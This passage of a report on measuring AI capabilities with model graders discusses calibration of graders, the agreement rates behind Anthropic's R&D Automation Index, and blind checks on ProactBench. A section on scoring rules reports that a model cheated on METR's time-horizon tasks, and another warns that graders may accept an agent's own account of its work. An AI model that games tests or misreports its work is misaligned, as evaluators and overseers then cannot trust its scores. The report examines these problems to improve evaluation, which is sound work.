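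Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with its interval. A clear difference rules out using shared error rates, but failing to find one doesn't make them safe to use. On mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction still ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. In a simulation where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores.

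The check also needs human labels for both models, which cancels much of the saving. An evaluator who repeatedly compares the same two models could reuse those labels, but a newly released model has none.

### Calibrating the verdicts of several graders

Evaluators can also calibrate individual verdicts instead of the overall score, using labelled examples to learn how far to trust each rating or vote. The evidence for this is mixed, and little of it bears directly on inflation.

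Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, asked whether an evaluator with many graders should drop the weak ones. On four benchmarks, panels of 38 to 174 graders chose the better of two answers, and the right choice was known. Software combined their votes into a probability for each pair. Li scored these probabilities by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Perfect predictions score 0, and a probability of 50% for every answer scores 0.69.

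On JudgeBench, keeping only the five most accurate graders improved the log loss from 1.22 to 0.59 and raised accuracy from 74% to 79%. Li then used half the labelled pairs to fit a curve that adjusts the probabilities. After this adjustment, the full panel did better than the best five, scoring 0.016 against 0.019 (lower is better). The full panel also beat the best five on the other three benchmarks, although on one of them it did no better than the best ten.

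Li's explanation is that weak graders still provide information. A grader that is wrong 70% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the software can reverse its votes. Disagreement among graders also identifies difficult pairs, for which the probability should be less extreme.

The argument is sound, but the calibrated results look too good. A log loss of 0.016 means giving the right answer a probability of about 98%, using votes that had picked the right answer only 74% of the time. The curve has three adjustable numbers, and Li reports that calibration barely changes the order of the scores, so it is hard to see where the extra accuracy comes from. The right answer may nearly always have had the same code in the data, in which case the curve could learn to favour that code however the graders voted. When Li trained a second model on the votes, the log loss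 reached the lowest value the software allowed on all four benchmarks. Li attributes this to memorising the labelled pairs, but that should not help so much on new pairs. Until someone rules out a problem with how the answers were coded, the reversal is weak evidence for keeping every grader.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested calibration on rating scales. For each text, their system picks the graders predicted to be most reliable from a pool of ten and averages their ratings. They measured agreement with human ratings using Kendall's tau, which compares how two sets of ratings rank the same texts and equals 1 when the rankings match. They then recalibrated each grader by fitting a rising step function that maps its ratings to human ratings.

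| Task | Tau before calibration | Tau after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Whether answers stick to the supplied documents | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Whether summaries are complete | 0.49 | 0.46 |

These changes are about as large as the variation between runs of the uncalibrated system. Some individual graders changed more. On one set of summaries, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.62 to 0.54 because calibration turned many of its 5s into 4s, making it too harsh. For several weak graders, calibration gave every text the same rating, which left no ranking to compare.

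Kendall's tau is a poor test of whether calibration removes inflation, because it doesn't measure how high the ratings are. If a grader rated every summary one point too high, subtracting a point would remove all the inflation and leave tau unchanged.

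## What calibration evidence do published capability figures give?

To correct a published figure, readers need to know how often the grader made each kind of mistake. Developers may publish only how often the grader agreed with people, which doesn't show whether its errors raised or lowered the figure. For example, Anthropic's widely reported 2026 figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The main checks on that figure are agreement rates, which are compatible with a true share well below or well above 26%.

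### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

The figure comes from the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to track how much AI contributes to building its successors. The index rates work on six levels, from AL0 to AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* explains that AI has no part in AL0 work and does AL5 work fully autonomously. At AL4, or "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, with human oversight. Anthropic put 26% of its measured work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and put no area of work at AL5.

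To get these shares, Anthropic sampled weeks of its employees' work and sorted roughly 15,000 tasks into 542 categories. A Claude agent researched the work, and a separate Claude grader rated it. Although the headline number is a share of work above a threshold rather than a success rate, it also depends on a grading prompt. If the prompt misplaces the line between AL3 and AL4, the share will be wrong, and sampling more tasks won't correct it.

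Chance matters much less. If the 15,000 tasks were independent, the margin of error would be under one point either way. The real margin is wider because tasks from the same person's week resemble one another.

Anthropic compared the ratings with those of its employees.

| Comparison | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Claude and employees chose the same level | 59% |
| Two employees chose the same level | 35% |
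| Claude and employees were within one level | 97% |

### What the agreement rates establish

Noisy human ratings can explain why Claude matched employees more often than they matched one another. Suppose Claude always picks the level a typical employee would choose, and each employee picks that level 59% of the time. Two employees would then both pick it 35% of the time (0.59 × 0.59), and would sometimes agree on another level too. The published rates are close to this, so they are consistent with Claude usually giving the typical employee's answer.

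That is evidence in the index's favour, but the employees' ratings are a weak standard to judge it by. If two employees agree only 35% of the time, the definitions of the levels leave a lot to personal judgment. Employees may also share a bias, for example by remembering the tasks Claude did well and forgetting how much they had to fix. Averaging more employees' ratings would reduce their random disagreements but not a shared bias.

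The 97% is much less reassuring than it seems, because an error of one level is enough to move work into or out of the 26%. If 10 of the 26 points belong at AL3, the true figure is 16%, even though all of those ratings are within one level of the right answer. If instead 10 points of the work rated AL3 belong at AL4, the true figure is 36%.

The agreement rates allow even larger errors. Subtracting 59% from 97% shows that 38% of the ratings differed from the employees' by exactly one level. If the checked ratings represent the whole sample, employees could in principle have put all of the AL4 work at AL3, making the figure 0%, or moved 38% of all the work up from AL3 to AL4, making it 64%. Neither extreme is plausible, since the disagreements almost certainly fall at several levels and in both directions, but the agreement rates alone can't rule them out.

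Even a grader that errs at the same rate in both directions can inflate a share like this one. Suppose 40% of the work is truly at AL3 and 20% at AL4, and the grader puts a fifth of each group at the other level. Eight points move up and four move down, so the grader reports 24% at AL4 instead of 20%. The share is inflated because more work lies just below the line than just above it, as with false passes on hard tests.

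The February figure provides a partial check. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, the grader can't have wrongly rated much work as AL4 in February, because it put less than 1% there. But more work may have been close to the line by August. For example, if the grader always rates a quarter of AL3 work as AL4, the error would add less than one percentage point in February if 3% of the work was at AL3, but ten points in August if 40% was. A constant error rate could therefore create part of the apparent growth, although it's hard to see how it could create most of it without a large real shift towards AL3.

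The most useful evidence would be a table that counts every combination of Claude's rating and the employee's rating. It would show how much of the work Claude rated AL4 got a lower rating from employees, and how much of the work Claude rated lower got an AL4 from them. Readers could then calculate the correction themselves. The employees would need to have rated the work without seeing Claude's ratings.

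According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The second caveat matters more here because Claude models researched and graded Claude's own contribution. If the research agent relied on summaries written by other Claude agents, it could make the same mistake as graders of computer-use agents that accept an agent's account of its own work. Comparing the ratings with those of employees who did the work is a sensible safeguard, but only if readers can see whether Claude's ratings were higher or lower.

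### What outside evaluators can add

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and have them monitor measurements such as this index. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the evaluators' access to internal data would be comparable to that of Anthropic's own employees. They could independently label a random sample of tasks and publish the counts.

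A November 2026 assessment by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, shows how confidentiality can limit what the public learns from this kind of access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up research at the company. How much work Claude leads is a separate question, since a task that Claude leads may save a week or almost no time.

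Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on points where another expert might have judged differently.

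Calibration counts should be easier to publish, because a six-by-six table of ratings would reveal very little about how Anthropic trains its models.

### A grader checked on 60 items

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), a much less prominent benchmark, shows what a small blind check can add. It tests whether a model notices needs that a user has implied but not stated. In one example, a user who has finished preparing for an event mentions loading a hatchback the next day. A good reply suggests packing in reverse order, so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first, while a polite goodbye fails the test.

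The benchmark has 198 conversations with 624 graded turns. GPT-5.4 plans each conversation and writes the pass, partial and fail criteria before the tested model replies. A second copy of GPT-5.4 then grades the reply and must quote the words that justify its verdict. The hardest turns come after the user has signalled that the task is finished. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate on these turns, at 37.2%, and 14 of the 16 models passed fewer than 20% of them.

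Harfi and colleagues checked the grader on 60 blinded items. A check of this size can expose a badly lenient grader, but it can't measure moderate inflation precisely. If the grader and the human raters disagreed on 10% of the items, with errors in both directions, the estimated inflation would have a margin of about plus or minus eight points, which is large when most models score below 20%. If the items were spread evenly over the 16 models, each model would have fewer than four, far too few to tell whether the grader treats the models alike.

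Low scores can limit how lenient the grader could have been. Llama 3.2 8B passed only 1.0% of the hardest turns, or about two of 191. Even if both passes were mistakes, the grader accepted only about 1% of that model's failures, though allowing for chance, the rate could be as high as about 4%. The grader may still be more lenient with stronger models, whose failures are probably more fluent and harder to recognise.

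GPT-5.5 comes from the same model family as the grader, GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 gives higher scores to replies written in its own family's style, it could exaggerate GPT-5.5's lead. To test for this, Harfi and colleagues also used a grader from another family.

They also checked two other parts of the benchmark. In one study, a model wrote replies with and without seeing the criteria for the hardest turns. People preferred the replies written with the criteria in 80% of the 144 comparisons that weren't ties. This suggests that people want the behaviour the criteria describe, but it provides no evidence that the grader applies them correctly.

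The other check tested whether the results depended on which assistant was used in the original conversations. All 16 models continue conversations between a user and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those conversations might have gone differently with another assistant. The researchers recreated 20 of them with GPT-5.5 as the assistant. The models' ranking stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical order. The original conversations also seemed slightly harder, so the published scores are probably a little low, although 20 conversations is a small sample.

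### When the scoring rule moves the figure

Scoring rules can also greatly change a headline number, even if the prompts stay the same. In June 2026, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

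The model behaves the same way in both cases and only the scoring rule differs, but the higher figure is at least 24 times the lower one. The gap is so large partly because of how evaluators calculate a time horizon. They fit a curve to the success rates on tasks of different lengths and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose success falls by 10 percentage points each time task length doubles. A scoring rule or a lenient grader that adds 20 points at every length then moves the crossing point by two doublings, which makes the horizon four times as long.

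The higher estimate, 270 hours, is also far beyond the range the test can measure. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it did not regard its June figures as robust. The estimate mostly shows that the curve no longer crossed 50% anywhere near the lengths of METR's tasks.

For someone who wants to delegate work, cheating is a failure, so the lower figure is the better guide. But that figure may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. The best solution is to close the shortcut and run the task again, as Liu and Han did when models downloaded the fixes for SWE-bench. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should publish both figures with the rule behind each, as ARC Prize does with its two harnesses.

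### What the guidance asks for

Published guidance covers part of what readers need. The International Network's 2026 guide to automated evaluation focuses on the protocol, including its rule that evaluators tune prompts on one set of items and report results on another.

Anthropic gives more direct advice on graders, though for wellbeing evaluations rather than capability tests. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a $5 million grant programme for research into how AI affects users' wellbeing, the company asks researchers to calibrate graders against labels from human experts, report the agreement, and read a sample of the transcripts. It also asks them to explain how simulated users may differ from real ones and to check them against real use where possible. The common faults it lists include scores that shift with superficial changes to a prompt, and evaluations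 in which a model "grades itself or its relatives".

The R&D Automation Index meets the first of these standards, since Anthropic compared its grader's judgments with employees' and published how well they agreed. But a Claude model grades Claude's work. Anthropic may have good reasons for not showing confidential research to a competitor's model, and its advice to outside researchers is only to "consider" a different grader. An open model running on Anthropic's own computers could provide a second opinion without exposing that research.

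The guidance recommends that tests of a model count both harmful answers and needless refusals, because a model can fail in either direction, but for the grader it calls only for agreement. It also suggests at least 100 items for complex conversations and 1,000 for simpler tests, but gives no minimum number of human labels. A researcher could follow all of this advice and still publish an inflated score with no sign of whether it was too high or too low.

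### What a report should state

Readers can judge and correct a score if the evaluator publishes a few facts with it. The table shows what the developer of the office agent might report after the managers have labelled a random sample of 300 of the 1,000 results.

| What to state | Example for the office agent |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Full text of the task, simulated-user and grading prompts, and a list of the records the grader received |
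| How the developer chose them | Compared ten task prompts and revised the grading prompt on separate tasks, then froze all the prompts |
| Grader | Exact model version and settings |
| Reference labels | 300 random results, labelled by managers who did not see the verdicts |
| False passes | 36 of 120 failures (30%, margin of 8 points) |
| False rejections | 9 of 180 successes (5%, margin of 3 points) |
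| Raw score | 69% (interval 66% to 72%) |
| Corrected score | 60% (interval about 55% to 65%) |

PPI++ produces the corrected score using the grader's verdicts on the other 700 results. The score still measures performance with simulated colleagues, so the developer should add a comparison with real ones or state clearly that nobody has made one.

The main objection to publishing full prompts is that other developers could then train their models on the test. That is a good reason to keep the tasks and reference answers private, but a much weaker reason to hide the general grading instructions. A developer that keeps some prompts private can let an outside evaluator check them and publish the error counts.

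The cost of labels is harder to avoid, because each tested model needs its own error rates. A developer comparing ten models would need 3,000 labels to repeat this check for all of them. If it can afford labels for only three, it should give corrected scores for those three and mark the other seven as uncorrected.
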